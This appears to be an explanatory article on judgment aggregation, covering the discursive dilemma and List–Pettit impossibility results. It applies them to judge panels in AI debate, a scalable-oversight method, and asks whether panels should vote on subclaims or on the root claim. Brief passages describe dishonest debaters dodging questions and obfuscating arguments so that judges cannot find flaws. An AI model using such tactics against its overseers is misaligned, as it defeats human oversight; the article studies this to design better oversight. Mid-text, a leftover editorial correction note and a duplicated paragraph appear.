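# The discursive dilemma in AI debate: whether judge panels should vote on the subclaims or on the final claim

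## What is the discursive dilemma, and how does it arise in an AI debate?

The discursive dilemma can arise when a group votes on logically connected claims. A majority can accept each reason for a conclusion while a majority also rejects the conclusion, even though no member has made a logical error. Legal scholars first described the problem in courts where several judges decide a case together. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since built a small field around it, judgment aggregation theory, which studies how to combine many people's yes-or-no judgments into one set of judgments for the group.

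AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI system, decides which side is right. The debaters often break the claim into subclaims. If a panel replaces the single judge, someone has to decide whether it votes on the subclaims or on the final claim. Because of the discursive dilemma, that choice can determine which side wins.

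### How an AI debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the original debate game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers treat as an empirical question. If lying is harder, training AI systems to win debates should also train them to tell the truth.

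Debate is meant for work that is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But paying experts to read every draft in full during training would be far too expensive.

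A debate avoids this by following a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with prime numbers. One debater states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. They repeat these steps on the chosen half until they are arguing about one number. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty splits. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that one number is prime.

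In an AI debate, one debater, the proponent, defends a root claim, and the other, the critic, attacks it. The proponent breaks the root claim into subclaims, and a connection rule determines whether the root claim is true based on which subclaims are true. The simplest connection rule is that the root claim is true if and only if all the subclaims are true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call this kind of decomposition a classic debate strategy. They also consider looser rules, such as one that counts a claim about a research field as true if most of the published papers support it.

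In recursive debate, the debaters focus on one subclaim after another. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI research from late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that they moved to this format because the dishonest debater in free-form debates between people kept dodging questions and steering the conversation away from the weak parts of the argument. Under their stricter rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and may object to parts of the other side's argument. The other side either concedes an objection or challenges it, and one challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The judge's decision about the last round settles the entire debate. The rules treat an argument as correct if a debater cannot show a flaw in it, and a dishonest debater can exploit this default by making arguments too large for anyone to search for flaws.

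*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a more everyday example from code review. One AI system, the proponent, writes a large change to a program, and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The proponent traces through the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the proponent cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person who has not read the change, and perhaps could not follow it, can then check the version number and name the winner.

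Recent formal work keeps this feature. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which the proponent makes a series of numerical claims and the critic may stop the process at any of them. The verifier then rules on the disputed claim alone, and whoever is right about it wins everything. If the critic never objects, the proponent wins.

Panels enter the story early. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believed, and among the possible remedies they listed a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. They did not go into what the judges would vote on when an argument has several parts. (This kind of vote is different from the one in "multi-agent debate", a technique in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote among themselves. *Debate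 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates that technique from debate before a judge, and only the latter is at issue here.)

### Three judges, two subclaims

Suppose the root claim is that a piece of AI-written code is safe to merge into a product. Everyone agrees that this is true if and only if two subclaims are true: the code does what the specification requires (A), and it opens no security hole (B). Three judges listen to the debate and form these views.

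| | Subclaim A | Subclaim B | Root claim (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 |

Each row is one judge's judgment set, which is that judge's answers to all the propositions at issue. All three sets are consistent. Judge 2 thinks the code works but has a security flaw, and so would not merge it. Judge 3 thinks it is secure but does the wrong thing.

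Under the premise-based rule, the panel takes a majority vote on each subclaim and derives the root verdict by the connection rule. A and B both pass, so the root claim stands and the proponent wins. Under the conclusion-based rule, each judge forms a verdict on the root claim and the panel takes one majority vote on it. The root claim fails, so the critic wins, even though every judge holds the same opinions in both counts. A split profile is a set of votes on which the two rules give opposite root verdicts.

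The bottom row is odd in itself because it commits the panel to the view that the code works and is secure, and that code which works and is secure should not go in.

When the connection rule requires every subclaim to hold, the two voting rules can disagree in only one way, with the premise-based rule accepting the root claim and the conclusion-based rule rejecting it. Suppose the number of judges is odd. The conclusion-based rule accepts the root claim when more than half of the judges each accept every subclaim. Those judges also form a majority for each subclaim separately, so the premise-based rule accepts the root claim too. But the premise-based rule can also accept it when a different majority supports each subclaim. In a panel of three, for example, judges 1 and 2 may accept A while judges 1 and 3 accept B, so both subclaims pass even though only judge 1 accepts both. A proponent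 who has to win every subclaim therefore never does worse under the premise-based rule, and a critic never does worse under the conclusion-based rule.

The premise-based rule can even accept a root claim that every judge rejects. If we add a third subclaim, such as that the code runs fast enough, and each judge doubts a different one of the three, every subclaim still passes by two votes to one. But all three judges now reject the root claim that the code is safe to merge, and the premise-based rule would merge it anyway.

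### Where the problem came from

The modern discussion goes back to *Unpacking the Court* (1986) by Kornhauser and Sager, which describes a criminal appeal. The defendant argues that the police coerced the confession and that the jury was improperly selected. Either fault would be enough to overturn the conviction. One of the three judges accepts only the complaint about the confession, another accepts only the complaint about the jury, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes issue by issue, each complaint fails by two to one and the conviction stands. Yet two of the three judges believe the trial was defective, and each would have reversed the conviction if sitting alone.

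This table has the same structure as the one about the code. The conviction stands if and only if the confession and the jury were both sound, so the defendant, like the critic, needs only one good objection. Kornhauser and Sager thought the issue-by-issue result was unfair to the defendant, but they also saw a benefit in voting on issues, which can help a court treat confessions, or juries, consistently across cases.

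The article also distinguishes preferences from judgments. Three children who vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf are expressing preferences, and none of them can be wrong. Three stewards at a racecourse who vote on whether one jockey cut off another are making judgments, so if they disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. Judges in an AI debate are like the stewards. We count their votes to find out whether the claim is true, not to satisfy their wishes. So if a majority of judges would be unhappy with an outcome, that counts against it only as evidence that it is wrong.

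Kornhauser and Sager named the phenomenon the doctrinal paradox. Most later accounts repeat the version in their *The Many as One* (2004), a lawsuit in which the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they proposed that a court facing the paradox should discuss the matter openly and vote on which way of counting to use, and they have not claimed that one way is always better.

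The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond courts. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), he has three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. A majority says yes to each question, but a majority also votes against the sacrifice. Pettit preferred the word "discursive" because any group that gives reasons for its decisions can face this problem, with or without legal doctrine. "Dilemma" seemed more accurate than "paradox" because the group must choose between two procedures that both have drawbacks. It can vote on the conclusion and risk contradicting the reasons it has endorsed, or vote on the premises and risk doing what most of its members reject.

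Pettit also considers a case where any one reason is enough. The employees are to introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One employee believes it would do only the first, another only the second, and the last neither. Each reason gets one vote out of three, but two of the three employees want the clock. The premise-based rule therefore gives a no and the conclusion-based rule a yes, the reverse of the code example. So which debater benefits from each rule depends on the connection rule. A proponent who offers several independent grounds for a claim, each sufficient, would rather have the panel vote on the claim itself.

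People often use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, clearly distinguishes them. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of counting, and stating it requires first identifying which propositions are premises and which one is the conclusion. The discursive dilemma emphasizes a contradiction among the propositions that the group accepts. The code panel accepts A, B, that the root claim is true if and only if A and B are both true, and that the root claim is false. These four propositions cannot all be true, and seeing this doesn't require labelling any of them as a premise or conclusion. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List later turned the contradiction into a theorem about voting rules in general.

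Mongin says that dropping the labels may be a questionable simplification for law. The same is probably true of debate, which has a root claim and subclaims by construction. The conflict of methods is therefore the more pressing half of the problem for whoever designs a debate.

*Correction: the paragraph just above breaks the brief by using the first person and commenting on the writing. Please delete it, along with this note, and use the next paragraph instead.*

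Mongin remarks that dropping the labels may be a questionable simplification for law. The same may be true for debate, because a debate is built from a root claim and subclaims. The conflict between methods of counting votes is therefore the more pressing half of the problem for anyone designing a debate.

### One panel or several

Whether anyone notices a split depends on how the organisers use their judges. If one panel votes on every subclaim, each judge fills in a complete row of the table, and anyone with the ballots can work out both verdicts and see whether they agree. But a claim that divides into three subclaims at each of three levels has 27 claims at the bottom, so three judges would have to cast 81 votes. Recursive debate was meant to spare judges that work.

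A different panel could rule on each subclaim, with programmers judging whether the code works and security specialists judging whether it is safe. No judge would then assess the root claim as a whole, so the conclusion-based rule would have no votes to count. Suppose the programmers pass A by 2–1 and the specialists pass B by 2–1. If a single panel had judged both subclaims, the same totals could have come from the votes in the table above, where the root claim loses, or from two judges who accept both subclaims and one who rejects both, in which case the root claim wins. The result depends on how many judges accept both subclaims, and separate panels don't provide that information.

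Pettit would not count this as a loss. On his view, the overlap between majorities is no reason for or against a decision, and a group that wants others to be able to challenge its reasoning should ignore it. It is less clear that a debate panel should ignore the overlap, because it may be evidence about whether the root claim is true.

Finally, one panel can hear everything and vote only on the root claim, which is the conclusion-based rule. A split stays hidden here too, unless the judges also record their views on the subclaims, and a losing proponent cannot tell which subclaim caused the loss.

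### Why recursive debate is premise-based

Unlike these procedures, recursive debate has the panel vote only once, on the subclaim in dispute. But if the connection rule requires every subclaim to hold and the critic is capable, it gives the same verdict as the premise-based rule. This follows from the rules of the game, so no experiment is needed to show it.

In the code panel example, the proponent wins whether the critic attacks A or B, because judges 1 and 2 uphold A and judges 1 and 3 uphold B. Two of the three judges think the code should not go in, but the critic can't use that majority to win.

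In general, a critic who wants to win attacks the subclaim with the fewest supporters on the panel. If that subclaim loses the vote, the root claim is rejected. If it survives, every other subclaim would have survived too, since each has at least as many supporters. This single vote therefore gives the same result as the premise-based rule, which accepts the root claim exactly when no subclaim would lose a majority vote.

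The argument assumes that the critic can predict how the panel will vote. The weakest subclaim here is the one the judges doubt most, which need not be the false one. The argument also assumes that the judges would vote the same way on a subclaim however the debate reached it. Barnes and colleagues allow judges to read the earlier rounds for context, so their opinion of the root claim could influence their vote on a subclaim.

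A critic who challenges the wrong subclaim helps the proponent. If the panel would reject just one of *k* subclaims and the critic picks one at random, the root claim is rejected with probability 1/*k*. Li and colleagues design their protocol for a critic who cannot tell which subclaim is false and has to sample, so they run the debate many times to make up for the misses. But in a single run, the proponent wins more easily in a recursive debate with a fallible critic than under the premise-based rule, and more easily under that rule than under the conclusion-based one.

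Some protocols also don't let the critic choose what to debate further. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, to make the test deliberately harsh. In the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic assigns a probability to each subclaim and the proponent decides which one to debate further. We would need a further argument to show that the equivalence with the premise-based rule holds in either format.

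Where it does hold, it holds for the claims on which the panel votes. If the debaters split A into parts, and split those parts again, the root claim stands when every claim at the bottom would win a majority. A majority might accept each part of A and still reject A if asked about it directly, so a split can occur at every level of the tree. The theory of debate doesn't account for this, because it models human judgment as a single source of answers. In the proof by Li and colleagues that no protocol of their type can do better, the value of the root claim is computed upwards from the answers at the bottom of the tree. If a panel's majority vote replaces that single source, the premise-based verdict is correct by definition, even when most of the panel would disagree with it.

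## Can any voting rule avoid the contradiction?

The three judges on the code panel each gave consistent answers, yet their majorities accepted A, accepted B and rejected "A and B". Replacing majority voting with another rule, such as requiring two-thirds support or unanimity, is not enough to solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that any rule meeting a short list of modest-looking conditions fails for some combination of votes.

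### The 2002 theorem

Suppose *n* ≥ 2 judges answer yes or no to every proposition on an agenda that contains at least A, B, "A and B", and their negations. Judge *i*'s judgment set, Jᵢ, contains the propositions that judge accepts. A voting rule F takes all the judges' sets and returns a single set for the panel, J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ). The theorem concerns four conditions on F.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
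|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of votes, as long as each judge's own answers are rational | The domain of F contains every (J₁, …, Jₙ) in which each Jᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed |
| Collective rationality | The panel answers every question, never accepts a claim along with its negation, and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | J contains exactly one of φ and ¬φ for every φ on the agenda, and if J entails φ, then φ ∈ J |
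| Anonymity | It makes no difference which judge holds which views | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) stays the same however the judges are reordered |
| Systematicity | The panel's answer on a claim depends only on which judges accept it, and in the same way for every claim | There is one function f from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1} such that φ ∈ J if and only if f(v₁(φ), …, vₙ(φ)) = 1, where vᵢ(φ) is 1 if φ ∈ Jᵢ and 0 if not |

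Majority voting on every proposition, with an odd number of judges, meets all of these four conditions except collective rationality. The theorem is that no rule meets all four.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity. Together they mean that only the number of yes votes can matter, so two claims with equally many supporters must get the same answer. In the code panel, A, B and "not both A and B" each have two supporters (judges 2 and 3 support the last), so the panel must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, then A and B commit it to "A and B", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "A and B", because it has rejected "not both A and B". But "A and B" implies A, which the panel has not accepted, so its judgments are again inconsistent.

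We can build a larger odd panel by adding judges in pairs, one who accepts both subclaims and one who rejects both. Each pair gives one more supporter to A, to B and to "not both", so the three still have equal support. If half the judges on an even panel accept both subclaims and the other half reject both, "A and B" has as much support as its negation, and the panel has to accept both statements or neither.

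This argument does not depend on the threshold. With a two-thirds threshold, the code panel still contradicts itself, since two votes out of three are enough to accept a claim. If the panel requires unanimity for every claim, it accepts neither A nor its negation, and the same is true of B and the root claim.

Giving an experienced judge extra votes doesn't help either. *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (Mongin, 2012) explains that Pauly and van Hees later replaced anonymity with a much weaker condition, that there be no dictator, and the impossibility remained. A dictator is a judge whose judgment set the panel always adopts. Having a dictator does satisfy the other conditions, because one consistent person gives consistent answers. The original debate game had this arrangement because it used a single judge.

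### Counting different claims differently

Systematicity is the easiest condition to attack. List and Pettit themselves describe it as more controversial than the others, and Mongin sees nothing in its favour except technical convenience. Subclaims are reasons for the root claim, not the other way round, so it is unclear why a panel should count votes on both in the same way. A panel might reasonably let a simple majority decide whether the code works but require unanimity on whether it is secure.

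Independence requires the panel's answer on each claim to depend only on the judges' votes on that claim. Formally, if the same judges accept φ in two combinations of votes, (J₁, …, Jₙ) and (J′₁, …, J′ₙ), then φ ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) if and only if φ ∈ F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ). List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation: a survey*, defend independence mainly as a protection against insincere voting. Critics reply that it ignores the logical links between claims, which are the source of the problem.

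The first impossibility theorems with independence applied only to rich agendas. Pauly and van Hees assumed that for any two subclaims the panel also votes on every combination of them, such as "A but not B". On such an agenda, an independent rule either has a dictator or returns the same answers whatever the judges think. The theorem doesn't apply to the code panel, since the only combination it votes on is "A and B". Dietrich and List, Nehring and Puppe, and Dokow and Holzman then worked out which agendas lead to impossibility in general, which depends on the chains of inference between claims.

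A proposition φ conditionally entails ψ if there is a set Y of propositions on the agenda, possibly empty, such that Y and φ together entail ψ, while Y is consistent with φ and also with ¬ψ. Because Y is consistent with ¬ψ, it does not entail ψ by itself. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, negations included.

The version of the theorem that Mongin presents adds a mild condition on voting rules, that the panel must accept whatever all the judges accept. It concerns agendas with two properties. The agenda is path-connected, and it contains a minimally inconsistent set of propositions (one that becomes consistent if any member is removed) that also becomes consistent if two of its members are negated. For such an agenda, the only independent rules that satisfy this condition, universal domain and collective rationality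 are dictatorships. With three or more judges the converse also holds, so an agenda that lacks at least one of these properties allows a rule that meets the same conditions without a dictator.

The further property excludes rules like one that List and Puppe describe, which accepts a claim if an odd number of judges accept it. For a panel with an odd number of judges, this rule gives consistent results on the agenda A, B and "A if and only if B", but an extra yes vote can make a claim fail, which no one would want in a debate. Nehring and Puppe's version of the theorem requires that extra support never hurt a claim, so path-connectedness is the only condition it needs on the agenda.

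These results extend one from 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a similar list of conditions unless one person dictates the result. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their theorem about independence. Their theorem applies to rankings because "x is better than y" and "y is better than z" together imply "x is better than z".

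### Is a debate's agenda path-connected?

Suppose the code panel votes on four propositions: A, B, the root claim R, and the connection rule "R if and only if A and B". The following inferences are all conditional entailments.

| From | with the help of | follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and the connection rule | R |
| R | the connection rule | A |
| R | not A | the connection rule is false |
| The connection rule is false | A and B | not R |
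| Not R | not A | the connection rule |
| The connection rule | A and B | R |

The first two rows, and the same inferences with A and B exchanged, link A, B and R in both directions. Their contrapositives link the three negations. The last four rows form a circle from R to the falsity of the connection rule, to "not R", to the connection rule and back to R. Every proposition can therefore be reached from every other, so the agenda is path-connected. It also has the further property, because "not A", R and the connection rule are jointly inconsistent but become consistent if the first two are negated. A panel that wants independence here therefore has to accept a dictator.

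In practice, though, the designers of a debate would usually fix the connection rule in advance, and Mongin shows that a voting rule without a dictator then exists. The panel votes only on A, B and R. Learning that one claim is false can help show that another is false. For example, if R is false and A is true, B must be false. But it never helps show that another claim is true, so no chain leads from a no to a yes, and the agenda is not path-connected. Mongin's example of a rule without a dictator accepts a claim if every judge accepts it and otherwise rejects it. This is consistent because the judges all accept R exactly when they all accept both A and B.

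Suppose a panel of *n* judges counts their votes equally and accepts A, B and R when they get at least *a*, *b* and *r* yes votes, respectively. A short calculation shows that the panel can rule out the contradiction only if all three thresholds equal *n*, so that it accepts a claim only when every judge votes yes.

- If *r* judges accept everything and the rest accept nothing, R passes. A and B must then pass with the same *r* votes, so *r* is at least as large as *a* and *b*.
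- Now let *a* judges accept A and *b* judges accept B, with as little overlap as possible. Both subclaims pass, so R must pass, although at most *a* + *b* − *n* judges accept it (or none, if that number is negative).
- So *a* + *b* − *n* ≥ *r* ≥ *a*, which means that *b* = *n*. By the same reasoning *a* = *n*, and therefore *r* = *n*.

List and Puppe report a more general result. When the subclaims settle the root claim, every independent rule that respects unanimity and never penalises extra support is oligarchic. Under an oligarchic rule, a fixed group of judges, possibly the whole panel, decides whenever its members agree, and a default answer applies when they don't. If the default is no, a critic can win the debate by persuading one member of that group to doubt one subclaim.

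Even this option fails for some connection rules. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that most papers must support. In a small version, there are three subclaims, A, B and C, and the root claim is true if and only if at least two of them are. If the root claim is true and A is false, B must be true, so rejecting one claim can now force accepting another. If the root claim is false and A is true, B must be false. Steps like these connect the whole agenda, and the further property holds as well. Dictatorships are then the only voting rules left, even though nobody votes on the connection rule.

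### What the two rules give up

The premise-based rule violates independence on the root claim. In the code panel, the judges' views on the root claim are yes, no and no, and the rule accepts it. If judge 3 adopted judge 2's opinion that the code works but has a security hole, the judges' views on the root claim would not change. But B would now lose by two votes to one, so the rule would reject the root claim.

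*Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (Dietrich, 2006) proves that this exemption is enough to restore consistency if the subclaims are logically independent, meaning that any combination of yes and no answers to them could be correct. If the subclaims also settle the root claim and the panel has an odd number of judges, majority voting on the subclaims is arguably the natural choice. It is the only rule with universal domain and collective rationality that treats all judges alike, treats all subclaims and their negations alike, and never rejects an accepted subclaim because more judges support it.

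Debaters will not always supply logically independent subclaims. A proponent might claim that a function handles empty inputs, that it handles very long inputs, and that it handles both. The third subclaim combines the first two, so a panel can accept the first two and reject the third, which recreates the original contradiction among the subclaims.

Giving priority to the subclaims is only one way to restore consistency. List and Pettit point out that a group could instead keep the majority's verdict on the conclusion and overturn its verdict on a premise. List and Puppe note that when the connection rule is also on the agenda, any three of the four propositions can serve as the premises. The code panel therefore has four ways to repair the contradiction.

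| Majority votes that stand | What the panel must then conclude |
|---|---|
| A, B and the connection rule | The code is safe to merge |
| A, the root claim and the connection rule | The code has a security hole |
| B, the root claim and the connection rule | The code does not do what the specification requires |
| A, B and the root claim | The connection rule is false, although all three judges accept it |

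The first repair suits debate better because the debaters present the subclaims as reasons for the root claim. The case for it is weaker in the middle of a recursive debate, where each claim is both a reason for the claim above it and a conclusion from the claims below it.

The conclusion-based rule gives up completeness. A single vote on the root claim cannot produce a contradiction, but it may leave the subclaims undecided. If the panel accepts "A and B", both subclaims follow, and a majority of the judges accept each of them. If it rejects "A and B", it is committed only to at least one subclaim being false. That is enough to name the winner of the debate. But if the panel then takes majority votes to find out which subclaim failed, it may accept them all and contradict its rejection of "A and B".

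### When every judge rejects the root claim

More troublingly, the premise-based rule can accept a root claim that every judge rejects, as in the code panel with a third subclaim. List and Pettit illustrate this with a longer version of Pettit's pay-rise story, in which the employees also ask whether they could bear the loss of pay.

| | Danger serious? | Protection effective? | Loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
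|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 0–3 |

The premise-based rule requires the judges to give it up, though none of them thinks they should. When the code panel had only two subclaims, the rule's result at least matched judge 1's verdict.

An odd panel cannot accept both of two subclaims while unanimously rejecting the root claim. If all *n* judges reject the root claim, each must reject at least one subclaim, so there are at least *n* votes against subclaims. With only two subclaims, at least half the panel must vote against one of them, and on an odd panel that is a majority. With three subclaims, any odd panel of three or more can spread its votes against them so that all three pass. With more subclaims, the margins can be larger. If nine judges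 each reject a different one of nine subclaims, every subclaim passes by eight votes to one, and all nine judges reject the root claim.

The premise-based verdict isn't obviously wrong in such a case, since eight of the nine judges think each particular doubt is mistaken. Mongin calls this kind of agreement against merging "spurious unanimity", because the judges reach the same answer for reasons their colleagues reject. Still, a debate designer may be uneasy about merging code that no judge would merge, and might hope to adjust the premise-based rule to at least respect unanimous verdicts.

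Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, worked out when such an adjustment is possible. They require independence only for the premises, but they require the panel to respect unanimity on every proposition, including the conclusion. With three or more judges, one judge must dictate the verdicts on the premises if three conditions hold, and a rule without such a dictator exists if any of them fails:

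- some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises;
- some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if an even number of the premises in it are negated;
- chains of conditional entailments link every premise, and every negated premise, to every other.

Suppose the root claim is true if and only if all three subclaims are. The three subclaims and the negation of the root claim form a minimally inconsistent set, so the first condition holds. With only two subclaims, the first condition fails, which fits the arithmetic above. The third condition fails for any number of subclaims, because no chain leads from rejecting one claim to accepting another. This leaves some room for a better rule. For example, a panel of five could require four yes votes for each of the three subclaims. If all three pass, there are at most three no votes in total, so at least two judges accept every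 subclaim and therefore the root claim.

Such a rule makes a yes harder to get than a no, and a variant of the theorem shows that some asymmetry of this kind is unavoidable. If a rule treats all the subclaims and their negations alike, and extra support never counts against a claim, the first condition alone produces a dictator. Simple majority voting on an odd panel treats yes and no alike, so it cannot be changed to respect unanimity without losing that symmetry.

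A higher voting threshold doesn't help with connection rules that count subclaims. Suppose a root claim is true if and only if at least three of five subclaims are true. Dietrich and Mongin's three conditions all hold in this case. If each of three judges accepts a different two of the first three subclaims and rejects the last two, every judge rejects the root claim. Yet the first three subclaims each pass by two votes to one, so the premise-based rule accepts it. Requiring unanimity on each subclaim creates the opposite problem. If each judge accepts three subclaims but no subclaim is accepted by all three judges, every judge accepts the root claim, but every subclaim fails and the rule rejects it.

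Mongin concludes that the premise-based method's democratic weakness "appears to be irreparable". This seems right for connection rules like the last one, but it is too pessimistic for a debate in which the root claim requires every subclaim to be true and the designers are willing to make the proponent's task harder.

### How far the theorems reach

Each of these theorems shows that a rule fails for at least one combination of votes, but not how often such combinations occur. Some panels may never produce one. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) identifies a condition under which an odd panel can safely take a majority vote on everything. The condition is that the judges can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. The majority then agrees with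 the middle judge on every proposition, and that judge's answers are consistent.

Judges who differ only in strictness can be ordered this way, but the judges on the code panel can't. If judge 1 is in the middle, the only yes vote on the root claim has a no on each side. If judge 1 is at either end, the votes on A or on B alternate. Discussion might bring colleagues' judgments into such an order. But under the premise-based rule, a proponent gains when different judges doubt different subclaims, so a debate designer has good reason to require universal domain.

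The theorems also assume that judges answer only yes or no. If the judges give probabilities instead, the panel can average them. If each vote in the code panel is treated as complete certainty, the averages are 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for "A and B", which are coherent. Mongin notes that averaging-type rules survive conditions on probabilities whose yes-or-no counterparts leave only dictators or oligarchs, although stronger conditions eliminate averaging-type rules too. But a debate has to end with a winner, and if the panel accepts every claim with an average above 1/2, it again accepts A and accepts B but rejects "A and B".

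The result for panels that vote on their own connection rule depends on what "if and only if" means. In the table of inferences above, it means only that both sides are true or both are false. Mongin thinks this is a poor model of disputes about legal doctrine, and the same objection applies to debate. Suppose a judge believes that code also needs documentation to be safe to merge. That judge would deny that working, secure code is always safe to merge, but could still accept A, B and R for a particular piece of well-documented code. Under the table's definition, those answers are inconsistent. If the connection rule instead describes what would make code safe to merge, the inferences from its falsity no longer hold and the agenda is no longer path-connected. The objection doesn't apply to List and Pettit's original theorem, because its root claim is simply "A and B".

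In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) asked whether the impossibility would disappear if a group voted only on claims about what must or may be true, and never on plain facts. In one of their models, situations form a ring, and each claim amounts to saying that the same fact *p* holds throughout some stretch of the ring. The stretches overlap, so two claims can together imply a third. For example, if a service is up throughout hours 1 and 2, and also throughout hours 3 and 4, it is up throughout hours 2 and 3.

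For suitable rings, these overlaps link all the claims, and any rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically must have a dictator. The symmetry condition is stronger than independence, and claims about rings of situations are very different from the subclaims of an ordinary debate. Still, the result shows that rewording the questions so that judges vote on whether code "must be" or "may be" safe is not guaranteed to prevent the problem.

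## How often do the two rules disagree, and which is right more often when judges are honest?

The impossibility theorems don't establish how often the two rules would disagree in practice, or which rule to trust when they do. If judges are honest, meaning that they vote for what they believe, we can use probability theory to answer both questions, but the answers depend heavily on what we assume about the judges.

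### Counting split profiles

Each judge can accept both subclaims, only A, only B, or neither, so three judges can vote in 4³ = 64 ways. The two rules disagree only if one judge accepts both subclaims, one accepts only A, and one accepts only B, as on the code panel. Three judges can fill those roles in six ways. If all 64 combinations of votes are equally likely, the chance that the rules disagree is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

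*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates the chance of collective inconsistency for larger panels and for judges with other leanings. In its model, judges vote independently, and each has the same probability as the others of holding any given judgment set.

| Chance that a judge accepts both / only A / only B / neither | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
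|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 99.9% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11% | 11.8% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9% | 12.2% | 34.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 0.1% |

In a very large panel, the share of judges with each judgment set is close to the probability that a judge holds that set. List uses this to prove that the chance of a split tends to 1 if a judge is more likely than not to accept A, more likely than not to accept B, and less likely than not to accept both. If any of these three inequalities is reversed, the chance tends to 0. The judges in the third and fourth rows of the table are almost identical, but the chance tends to 1 for one row and 0 for the other. In the top row, which is exactly on the boundary, each subclaim passes about half the time and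 a large panel almost never has a majority that accepts both, so the chance of a split tends to one in four.

Small panels are much less sensitive. For three judges in this model, the chance of a split is six times the product of a row's first three probabilities. That product is largest when each probability is one third, so the chance is at most 6/27, or about 22%.

"Equally likely" can also apply to tallies, which record how many judges hold each judgment set but not which judges hold it. The published version of List's paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), also considers this assumption, which voting theorists call an impartial anonymous culture. Three judges have 20 possible tallies and only one is a split, so the chance falls to 5%.

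Real votes may not resemble any of these models. List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in which Californians voted on three related environmental propositions. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters agreed with all three results. If a further decision had required exactly that combination of results, a direct vote on it would presumably have failed.

### When the judges differ from one another

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop the assumption that all judges have the same leanings. In their model, an adversary chooses each judge's voting probabilities from a fixed set of options, and each judge then votes at random according to those probabilities, independently of the other judges. They ask how high and how low the adversary can push the probability of a contradiction as the number of judges *n* grows.

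Liu and Xia prove that if every item on the menu gives each judgment set some minimum chance, each extreme must be zero, shrink exponentially with *n*, shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stay above some positive constant. The result holds for any number of subclaims, any connection rule and any voting thresholds. It also covers the equally likely case, which List's convergence theorem had left open. The 1/√*n* case arises only when the root claim depends on a single subclaim, so it hardly matters for debate. With three or more judges and the root claim "A and B", the probability either shrinks exponentially or stays above a positive constant.

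In one of their examples, every judge accepts both subclaims with a probability of either 64% or 70%, and splits quickly disappear as the panel grows, whatever the adversary does. But a mixed panel can split even when a panel of either kind of judge alone would not. Suppose programmers accept A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.3, while security specialists accept A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.95. A large panel of programmers would reject B, and a large panel of specialists would reject A, so both rules would reject the root claim in either case. If half the judges come from each group, each subclaim gets 62.5% of the votes on average, but only 28.5% of the judges accept both, so a large panel almost always accepts each subclaim while most of its judges reject the root claim.

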